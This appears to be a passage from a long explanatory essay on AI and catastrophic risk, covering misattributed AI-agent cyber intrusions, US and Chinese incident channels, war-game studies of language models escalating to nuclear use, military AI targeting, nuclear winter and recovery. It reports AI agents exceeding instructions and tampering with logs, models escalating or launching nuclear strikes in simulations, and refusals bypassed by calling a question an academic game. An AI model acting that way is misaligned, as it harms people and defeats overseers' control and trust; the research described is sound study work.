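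Investigators could trace an AI agent's attack correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about who was responsible. The evidence would lead to the American company's servers, where the agent was running, but no official had ordered the attack. Blaming the American government would be misattribution, because it neither ordered the attack nor carried it out. International law generally holds a state responsible for a company's actions only if the state directed, controlled or later endorsed them. Chinese leaders in a crisis might not believe that the company had acted alone, since governments that use hackers usually deny it.

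The company might also struggle to prove its innocence. AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, so engineers may be unable to reproduce an incident. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants raised this problem in May at a workshop held by NIST, the American standards agency. Logs would be the next best evidence, but AI agents can tamper with them, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

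### How often have governments answered with force?

States have very rarely responded to cyber operations with military force. The best-known cases involve armed groups that were already fighting the state that struck them. An American drone killed Junaid Hussain, a British hacker working for Islamic State, in Syria in 2015. In 2019, during several days of fighting with Hamas, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. It is hard to find a case of one state openly attacking another solely over a cyber operation. Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with open military force, though American officials blamed it for later cyberattacks on American banks.

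Cyberattacks can replace violence. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off retaliatory air strikes, and American forces reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead. Ordinary people also seem to treat cyberattacks differently from physical attacks. In survey experiments by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a physical attack with similar effects.

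This record is good evidence that a single break-in by an AI agent would not start a war, but it may be less reliable for agents than for people. State hackers usually work for governments that want to avoid war, so they have reason to hold back from attacks that would kill many people. An agent whose objective leaves out the risk of war has no such reason unless its developers train or restrict it. It could shut down a hospital or power station that state hackers would have left alone. NATO has said since 2014 that a severe enough cyberattack could trigger its promise of collective defence.

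### Voluntary rules for developers

The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA (a standards agency, an intelligence agency and a cybersecurity agency) is the American government's main response to agents that exceed their instructions. It sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments where developers test models.

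Many of the practices aim to keep an agent from reaching outsiders. Developers should give each agent access only to what its task requires, let it contact only approved parts of the internet, and be able to shut it down quickly. They should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in these defences often. After an incident, they should check that the defences work before restarting the agent. These steps would reduce the number of break-ins, which the invented calculation above suggests is very important.

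Other practices deal with disclosure. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want companies to inform victims, share details of incidents and near-misses with the government, and tell the public as early as feasible. The practices are voluntary, though companies must still obey existing reporting laws. The agencies have left a common severity scale for future work. Without one, a company has to judge for itself whether its agent's visit to a foreign network is worth reporting, and may be tempted to decide that it isn't.

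Excluding hijacked agents makes sense for engineers, because they need different defences against attackers. But it could cause trouble in a crisis, because on the first day nobody may know whether an agent misbehaved on its own or a third country tricked it, and a foreign government would need a warning either way.

Victims need to act quickly too. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported that in December CISA issued advice for government agencies and operators of essential services on containing intrusions by AI agents faster. Faster containment can limit the damage, but it won't reveal who was responsible.

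### A line between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks about AI risks in Switzerland in 2024, and the talks went badly. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls on technology. Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems.

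On 25 September, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue about AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two sides, apart from the Chinese preference for the term "AI". The next exchange was due by November.

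By early December, progress was hard to see. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries were establishing the channel, which suggests that it was not yet working. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. There was also no clear public sign that officials had held a separate session of the AI dialogue. Three days before the leaders met, the American government announced new limits on remote access to advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected.

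A working channel would help most if it carried warnings early. Suppose that Chinese officials would normally put a 20 per cent chance on an intrusion like the one at the power company being deliberate. Suppose also that the American government would warn them before they found the intruder in 80 per cent of accidents, but in only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, because a warning tends to spoil an attack. The officials should then revise their estimate as follows:

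| What Chinese officials hear | Chance that the intrusion was deliberate |
|---|---|
| A warning before they find the intruder | 1.5% |
| No warning | 54% |
| No warning, then a denial once they complain | 54% |

The denial changes nothing because a guilty government would deny it too. Once a channel exists, silence looks more suspicious, so the channel could do harm if companies report to their governments too slowly. In the Hugging Face case, the American government could not have passed on an explanation from OpenAI before 20 July, because OpenAI didn't have one. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. The American guidance does not yet meet the first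 requirement because it is voluntary.

An incident channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but he says whether it lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A company's account of what its agent did might reveal how the agent works or where the victim's defences are weak.

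The channel would have done little about the Chinese ship, because American commanders didn't know that AI was involved until shortly before the boarding. The two governments also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That work would have been more useful once the aircraft were in the air. A simpler precaution, taken earlier, would have been a label on the report stating that a chatbot had interpreted the manifest and that nobody had checked its conclusion.

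## How do AI models behave when they advise or command in a crisis?

The chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo only described a situation, and people decided what to do. Armed forces are also trying out language models that recommend actions. To see how these models behave, researchers have let them advise or run countries in simulated crises. The results bear on the argument about side effects because an instruction to win a crisis usually doesn't mention the people who would die in it, and a model will take them into account only if it has been trained to.

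### The first war games, in 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in an invented world of eight countries. In each run, one model controlled all eight countries for fourteen simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: calm, an invasion and a cyberattack. They scored each action from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear strike.

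All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the calm scenario, GPT-3.5 launched about one nuclear attack per game, or 0.21 per cent of the nearly 600 actions its eight countries took. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and respect human preferences, launched about 20 per game. It once explained, "We have it! Let's use it." Developers don't release models in that state, but Rivera and colleagues point out that safety training is fairly easy to remove.

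In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a crisis near Taiwan in which a new American AI weapon misfires and kills Chinese sailors. They then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up, and compared how often people and models chose each of 21 actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

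The teams simulated by the models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. The players' personalities made no significant difference, even when the researchers described them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths". A general who used such a model to predict a particular foreign leader's reaction might therefore learn little about that leader.

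### Three models with nuclear arsenals

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against one another as leaders of two nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced what it intended to do, then secretly chose its actual move from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

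Payne distinguishes the models' use of tactical nuclear weapons against military forces in the disputed area from a strategic attack on the enemy's homeland. The table gives the share of each model's appearances in which it went at least that far.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
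| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out war was much rarer. Each model took a side 14 times, so 7 per cent is a single case, in which Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn. GPT-5.2's two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. It had chosen a final warning in one game and a limited nuclear campaign in the other. (That is the paper's main account, though some of its footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice.)

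GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons much more often when the scenario set a deadline. In games without one, it used them in one of six appearances and never won. In games with one, it used them in all eight appearances and won six. In one of these games, it held back for 18 turns and then launched its nuclear campaign on the 19th, just before time ran out. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often threatened more than it did. Payne concedes that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Even so, anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it very restrained.

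In the entire tournament, no model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The most conciliatory move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

The scoring in Payne's game probably explains much of this. On each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a concession gained nothing. Real concessions can end a crisis, as when President Kennedy secretly agreed in 1962 to remove American missiles from Turkey, but players in the game had no way to make such a trade.

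### Single questions instead of long games

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) found far less nuclear use. It contains 151 short scenarios, about half on how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version of these scenarios five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force.

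Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons, and every other model did so in under 2 per cent of answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and threats and use together made up between 8 per cent of answers (for the Chinese model ERNIE) and 23 per cent (for GLM, also Chinese). Across all models, the combined rate was 31 per cent when the model was advising North Korea and 10 per cent when it was advising the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear policies. A quarter of the answers that the researchers reviewed for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

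Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation in a crisis, but it turned down nuclear arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Jensen and colleagues conclude that tests that cover only crises may not predict a model's advice about treaties.

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tested which considerations make a model favour war. He wrote five scenarios resembling recent or feared conflicts, including an invasion of a self-governing island, and varied seven facts in each to produce 640 versions. He asked GPT-4o-mini to rate its support for military action from 0 to 100, repeating the question 100 times for each version. The average rating was 35. Strong public support at home raised the rating by about 26 points, and good odds of victory raised it by 23. Heavy civilian deaths in the country under attack lowered it by only 6 points, less than any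 other drawback tested.

When Chupilkin gave one scenario to four more models, their average scores ranged widely, from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. A closing window of opportunity, the usual motive for a preventive war, made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini's score but raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's by 19 points. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also became less willing to invade when victory was likely, which Chupilkin suspects means it handled the scenario poorly.

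### How much depends on the wording

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in most of its games in Payne's tournament but almost never recommended them in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark. In a third experiment, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against a country that couldn't retaliate. Touchent told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and the prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs of every scenario, including one in which its country was already certain to win.

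So the same model can appear peaceful or aggressive, depending on what the experimenter rewards and leaves out. Touchent's prompt leaves out the other country's population, much as the grid controller's score left out the town. A launch removes any remaining doubt about winning, and the instructions attach no penalty to it. Some models applied values that the instructions left out. In the scenario where victory was already certain, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs. Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral language, and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't.

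Sonnet's launch rate also depended on language. It never launched in that scenario when the prompt was in Japanese. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet to write out all its analysis in a particular language. It launched in 93 per cent of runs with English analysis and 37 per cent with Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims, though he can't inspect the training data to check. The English result is more worrying, because Sonnet launched in only 40 per cent of runs without the instruction to write out its analysis.

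Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as a reason for optimism. They reran the calm scenario from Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model that had little safety training. Adding a short instruction to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because officers with no technical training could make the same changes.

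This is good evidence that careful instructions help, but it comes from one model and ten runs of each version. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the more peaceful countries still achieved their aims. If they didn't, a government that feared losing a war might notice and change the instruction. Fifty words made the model much calmer, so an equally short instruction could probably make it more aggressive.

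### What can a game show?

One objection is that the models know they are playing a game. Touchent told them so because some models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine took part when he called the decision a move in an academic game, so his launch rates describe models whose usual caution he had partly bypassed. Rivera and colleagues instead told the models that their actions would have real consequences, and the models still escalated. Those models might have guessed that the scenario was fictional, though, because the countries were named after colours.

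Payne considers a related criticism, that his Cold War setting led the models to copy Cold War behaviour. He replies that each model kept its own style whichever superpower it played, and that the three models behaved very differently despite being given the same background. This only partly answers the criticism, because the shared setting could still have made all three more willing to use nuclear weapons, despite their differences.

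The options offered to a model can also affect the result. Jensen and colleagues defend multiple choice by arguing that military planners also give leaders a short list of options. They tested the format by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models picked it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation, but reviewers could usually match the models' proposed alternatives to one of the original options. The added option mattered more for arms control, where models rejected the choice between cooperating and refusing in 14 of 24 answers and each time proposed cooperating with conditions.

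People escalate in games too. In Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that involved senior officials, a conflict with the Soviet Union grew into a nuclear war that killed about half a billion people. In a 2017 survey, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that nearly 60 per cent of Americans would approve of killing two million Iranian civilians with a nuclear weapon to avoid an invasion expected to kill 20,000 Americans. But Reid Pauly, another political scientist, found that officials and officers in earlier American war games were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) notes that systematic comparisons between people and models in realistic crises are still scarce. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players, so nobody can tell from their studies how much of the models' behaviour comes from the models and how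 much from the games.

No government has announced a plan to let a chatbot launch missiles, and Payne says that nobody is proposing it. He and Jensen and colleagues worry instead about the assessments and options that a model gives to the people who decide. When a model is advising, how readily it suggests nuclear threats matters more than how often its games reach all-out war. The experiments are not a basis for estimating the chance of escalation in a real crisis, and newer models may behave differently. But they do show that a model's restraint in one test is poor evidence of restraint in another, which makes it hard for an army to choose which model to buy.

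### Where armies already use AI

American officers have used language models for planning in a real war. In the campaign that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the American military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and had Anthropic's Claude built in. The *Washington Post* reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. American commanders said that people made the final decisions. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that language-model agents suit this kind of work better than older systems because they can turn a commander's general intention into a series of tasks. It also reports that companies are already building, testing or selling such agents for managing battles.

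On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials said it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to press reports, American investigators conducting a preliminary inquiry blamed outdated intelligence that still listed the building as part of a neighbouring naval base. Some members of Congress and outside critics asked whether AI had selected the school or made its selection more likely, but public accounts do not establish that it did either.

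Out-of-date records have caused such disasters without AI, as in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. But AI could make them more frequent even if it never invents a target. American forces said they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. If twenty teams had split the checking over those 24 hours, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. The real figures were different, because planners had prepared some of the targets long before. But when software finds targets faster, there is less time to check each one unless more people do the checking.

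Under its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon must treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, which here means AI that does not fully do what its users intend. One of the strategy's projects is to develop agents for everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Weeks later, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The refusal limited only the use of Claude, and other companies could still sell to the Pentagon.

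### Why rivals might delegate more

A commander may distrust an AI system and still hand decisions to it, because an enemy's system might otherwise act first. Hendrycks gives the example of a government that is sure it will be defeated unless it gives AI more control over its forces. Such a government might accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the AI.

The choice can look reasonable to the government. Suppose that delegating brings victory in the other 90 per cent of cases. Delegating is then better than certain defeat unless losing control is worse than defeat by more than nine times the amount by which victory is better. But the rival can reason in the same way, which puts the two governments in the same position as the twenty companies on the river. If both delegate and their risks are independent, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one loses control, and neither gains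 the advantage it sought.

Delegation can also make a threat more believable. An opponent who doubts that a president would order a retaliatory nuclear strike may still believe that a machine would carry one out. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats can be more credible for this reason. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on a launch order if an attack had killed the country's leaders, although it reportedly left the last step to officers in a bunker.

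Governments have strong reasons to limit what they delegate to AI. Leaders don't like to give up control of their weapons, and a system that attacks the wrong target or gives erratic advice is a military weakness. Jensen and colleagues found that a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of their escalation prompts. That inconsistency might deter a careful general from using the model, but it could also lead an impatient one to choose whichever answer he preferred. Speed matters most for jobs such as shooting down missiles, where people are too slow. Governments usually have hours or days to decide whether to start a war, so competition gives them much less reason to delegate that decision.

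### What the nuclear pledges cover

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues list them as the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are North Korea and Israel, which has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons.

These promises mainly cover the decision to launch. The 2022 American, British and French version also requires human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" that decision. Even this version allows an AI system to interpret satellite images or draft a list of options, as long as a person is involved. The promises also don't cover conventional attacks, which are a more likely way for a nuclear war to begin.

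Nobody can tell from a state's missiles alone whether it is keeping its promise. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that no method can verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation. It argues that a treaty between two states that used such models to make military decisions therefore could not realistically be enforced.

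Having a person oversee an AI adviser is a check only if that person is prepared to reject its advice. Rivera and colleagues warn that leaders overloaded with information may come to follow an AI adviser's proposals with little thought, in effect leaving the decision to the AI. Something similar has happened with simpler systems. In March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British jet returning from Iraq as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. In 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed the magazine's account.

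A more accurate warning system can make this problem worse. Suppose a system wrongly reports an attack once in 1,000 alerts and an officer catches 95 per cent of these errors, so one false report in 20,000 alerts gets through. If years of correct reports make the officer so trusting that he catches only 20 per cent, one in 1,250 gets through. The system would have to make one-sixteenth as many false reports to make up for his lost attention.

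For about a quarter of Jensen and colleagues' escalation prompts, a model that recommended a nuclear threat or strike in one run recommended something else in another. A president's adviser might not think to ask the same question again if the first report was fluent and the model had a good record. The adviser would have less reason for doubt than Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, because Petrov was already wary of the Soviet early-warning satellites.

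## Would such a war or collapse end humanity's future?

If a false alarm or a bad recommendation led to nuclear war, billions of people might die. Humanity could still recover, because the survivors might rebuild. Researchers have studied the possible death toll in some detail but have done very little work on recovery.

### How a nuclear war could starve countries that no bomb hits

In the worst scenarios, hunger kills far more people than the explosions do. The cause is nuclear winter, which would develop roughly as follows:

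1. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire. Where there is plenty to burn and little wind, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, which sends up a tall column of smoke.
2. Some of the soot reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Lower down, rain would clear it within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere it can stay for years.
3. Sunlight heats the soot, which makes it rise further, and winds spread it around the world.
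4. Less sunlight reaches the ground, so the land cools and less rain falls.
5. Crops ripen too late or die of cold, and harvests are poor for several years.
6. Countries use up their stored food and stop exporting, and people starve.

Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere in this way, though scientists expect even a small nuclear war to produce hundreds of times more soot.

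In 2022, Lili Xia of Rutgers University and nine colleagues combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the famine. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites their headline figures of over 2 billion deaths from a war between India and Pakistan and over 5 billion from one between the United States and Russia. Three of their scenarios show how the numbers grow:

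| War | Weapons | Soot in the stratosphere | Fall in crop calories | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 7% | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | Up to 50% | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States, Russia and others | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | About 90% | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

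Even a 7 per cent fall would be larger than any in the United Nations' records, which begin in 1961. In the largest war, farmland cools by nearly 15°C at the worst point. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, put the same amount of soot into two climate models. The planet cooled by more than 8°C on average in both, while the last ice age was about 5°C colder than today.

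### What the famine figures assume

In the scenario behind the table's last column, all international food trade stops and people finish their stored food by the end of the first year. Each country then feeds as many of its people as it can keep alive and gives the rest nothing. People also eat half of the grain that would normally go to livestock.

The death toll depends heavily on the assumption about trade. If the world shared its food equally, fed no crops to animals and wasted no food at home, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. So the larger war between India and Pakistan could starve 2.5 billion people or nobody, depending on what other countries did. Equal sharing is very unlikely. More than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, even though the world grew more than enough food, and India and Vietnam restricted rice exports during the 2008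 price rise, a far milder shock than a nuclear winter.

Sharing food would not be enough after the largest war, because the world would have only about a fifth of its usual supply. Xia and her colleagues left out some things that could help, such as hardier crops, greenhouses, seaweed and sugar made from wood. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage from ultraviolet light. The true toll could therefore be higher or lower.

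If the model is right, more than a billion people would still have food. Australia would do best because the wheat it relies on would suffer little, and New Zealand would also avoid the worst effects. Refugees might try to reach both countries. This would be the worst disaster in history, but far short of human extinction.

### How much soot would rise?

The main scientific dispute is about the fires. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), by Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the smaller war between India and Pakistan. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not much less than earlier studies had assumed, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removes it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

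Reisner and colleagues also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly at a height of 9 to 13 kilometres, and got results similar to those of earlier studies. So the two sides largely agree about how soot at that height would affect the climate, but disagree about whether it would rise that far. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) also traces their opposite conclusions to differences in the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

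Xia's co-author Alan Robock and others objected that the Los Alamos simulation had too little fuel and too much wind, and stopped too early. It also left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into clouds, which can push smoke higher. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues tested more fuel and defended their wind speed and simulation length. They conceded that the heat from clouds needs more research, and that their simulated city had not produced a firestorm. They argued that a firestorm was unlikely in the dense cities of India and Pakistan because most of the buildings are concrete.

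A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, modelled the same war in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). According to a comment on the forum post *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, the group did not estimate how likely firestorms were, but found a significant chance that soot would rise high if they formed. The bombings of 1945 are little help in estimating how likely firestorms are, because one formed in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki.

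We can infer little about a war between great powers from the Los Alamos result, because it concerns only 100 bombs of roughly the size used on Hiroshima. American and Russian warheads are typically several times more powerful and far more numerous. But the 4,400 weapons in Xia's largest war may be more than countries would use. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the American Congress requested, suggests that countries would use around half of their arsenals, and proposes 2,000 warheads as a realistic number for a large war. If soot rose in proportion to the number of weapons, that war would produce about 68 million tonnes, still more than the larger war between India and Pakistan would.

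Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the scientists who doubt nuclear war would cause severe cooling mostly work for the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, while those who predict it mostly work for universities and civilian agencies. A severe nuclear winter would hurt even a country whose first strike succeeded, so the result matters for nuclear strategy. The sceptics' affiliations are therefore a good reason to want independent checks, but they don't show that the Los Alamos fire model is wrong.

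The National Academies' review did not settle the dispute. It did no modelling of its own, did not link particular wars to particular outcomes, and excluded radioactive fallout because Congress had not asked about it. It found that the largest uncertainties were how the fires would behave and how people would respond, and it recommended that research groups run their models on the same scenarios. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

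### Could AI kill everyone?

In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and the deliberate heating of the planet. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the team, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

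They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. People live in too many places for the bombs to hit them all. Burning the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some scholars expect a few human populations to survive even an impact that large.

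RAND found disease harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But RAND could not rule out extinction from a combination of engineered pathogens if the AI could also kill the people who isolated themselves. It also found that a few hundred million tonnes of certain greenhouse gases, far more potent than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

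An AI could carry out any of these plans only if it aimed to cause human extinction, controlled the necessary machinery, could deceive or persuade people, and could keep running without them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's conclusion that extinction would not be plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

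This is strong evidence that side effects would not cause extinction through nuclear war. It is much weaker evidence about humanity's future, because Vermeer's team excluded every outcome short of extinction, including permanent collapse and permanent loss of control.

### Does it matter how long an AI has?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of these risks, replied that an AI would not need to kill everyone in one attack. Conquerors usually kill just enough people to make the others give in. The Netherlands, which had about 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that had taken control this way could then cause extinction by any method and take as long as it needed.

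This is a good reply if the AI wants people gone. It doesn't apply to a nuclear war that began by mistake, because nothing would be hunting the survivors afterwards. Their conditions would improve with time, since the effects on the climate would last only about a decade.

The reply has some force if people can no longer stop an economy that ignores them, like Critch and Russell's web of automated companies. Such an economy would also have unlimited time, and its pollution could build up without anyone intending it. Sulphur hexafluoride, for example, is an extremely potent greenhouse gas used to insulate electrical equipment. The world leaks roughly 9,000 tonnes of it a year, and at that rate would take more than 30,000 years to emit 300 million tonnes. An automated economy with a thousand times as much electrical equipment, leaking at the same rate per unit, would take just over 30 years.

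RAND argued that nobody could heat the planet this much unintentionally, because they would have to hide what they were doing. This argument against accidental extinction works only while people can still act on what they discover. In 2018, for example, scientists found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the government was able to close the factories, and within about a year emissions had fallen sharply.

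### Could the survivors rebuild?

A society could recover without restoring today's institutions or machines. Sienicki and Sienicki consider a society recovered if its people regain enough capacity for a viable future. Past recoveries are encouraging. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years, but the survivors kept their farms, universities and governments, and the population recovered within roughly two centuries. Hiroshima had regained its pre-war population by the late 1950s.

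Some losses lasted longer. When the palaces of Bronze Age Greece fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks lost writing for about four centuries. They regained it by adapting an alphabet from the Phoenicians, who had kept theirs. Hiroshima also had help from the rest of Japan. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no undamaged neighbour to learn from, although after a nuclear winter survivors could learn from Australia and New Zealand.

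Knowledge would probably survive in some form, because thousands of libraries hold copies of the same books. But books often leave out what skilled workers know from practice. In the 2000s, American nuclear weapons engineers had trouble making a material called Fogbank, because they had kept few records from the 1980s and almost everyone who had made it had left. Relearning the process took years, even for one of the world's richest governments. Survivors might therefore still understand the principles of electricity and vaccines but take generations to make computer chips again.

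Another worry is that the first industrial societies used up the coal that was easiest to reach. Britain mined about 2 billion tonnes between 1700 and 1850, and the world's known reserves are still about a trillion tonnes, but much of that is out of reach without modern machinery. Lewis Dartnell, a British scientist who has written about restarting civilisation, thinks that industry without fossil fuels would be difficult but possible. Brazil still makes some of its iron with charcoal, and dams can supply electricity. Survivors would also find enormous amounts of refined steel and copper in the ruins, whereas the first industrial societies had to start from ore.

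Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so people would probably reinvent it if they forgot it. The Industrial Revolution began only once, and one case is not enough to estimate reliably how likely it was. Survivors would know that industry was possible, which might help them more than any machine they inherited.

According to the RAND report, a slow recovery would leave people exposed to the next disaster. Natural disasters alone, however, would probably not kill everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on how long humans and their ancestors have survived, that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is less than 1 in 870,000, or a little over 1 per cent at most over 10,000 years. Survivors who had depended on supermarkets might be more vulnerable than Stone Age hunters, but they would understand germs and crop breeding.

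These reasons to expect recovery are limited evidence, because no global industrial society has ever collapsed, and the societies that did collapse were smaller and simpler. Confident claims that humanity would or would not recover are equally hard to support.

### How a war could cause a later disaster

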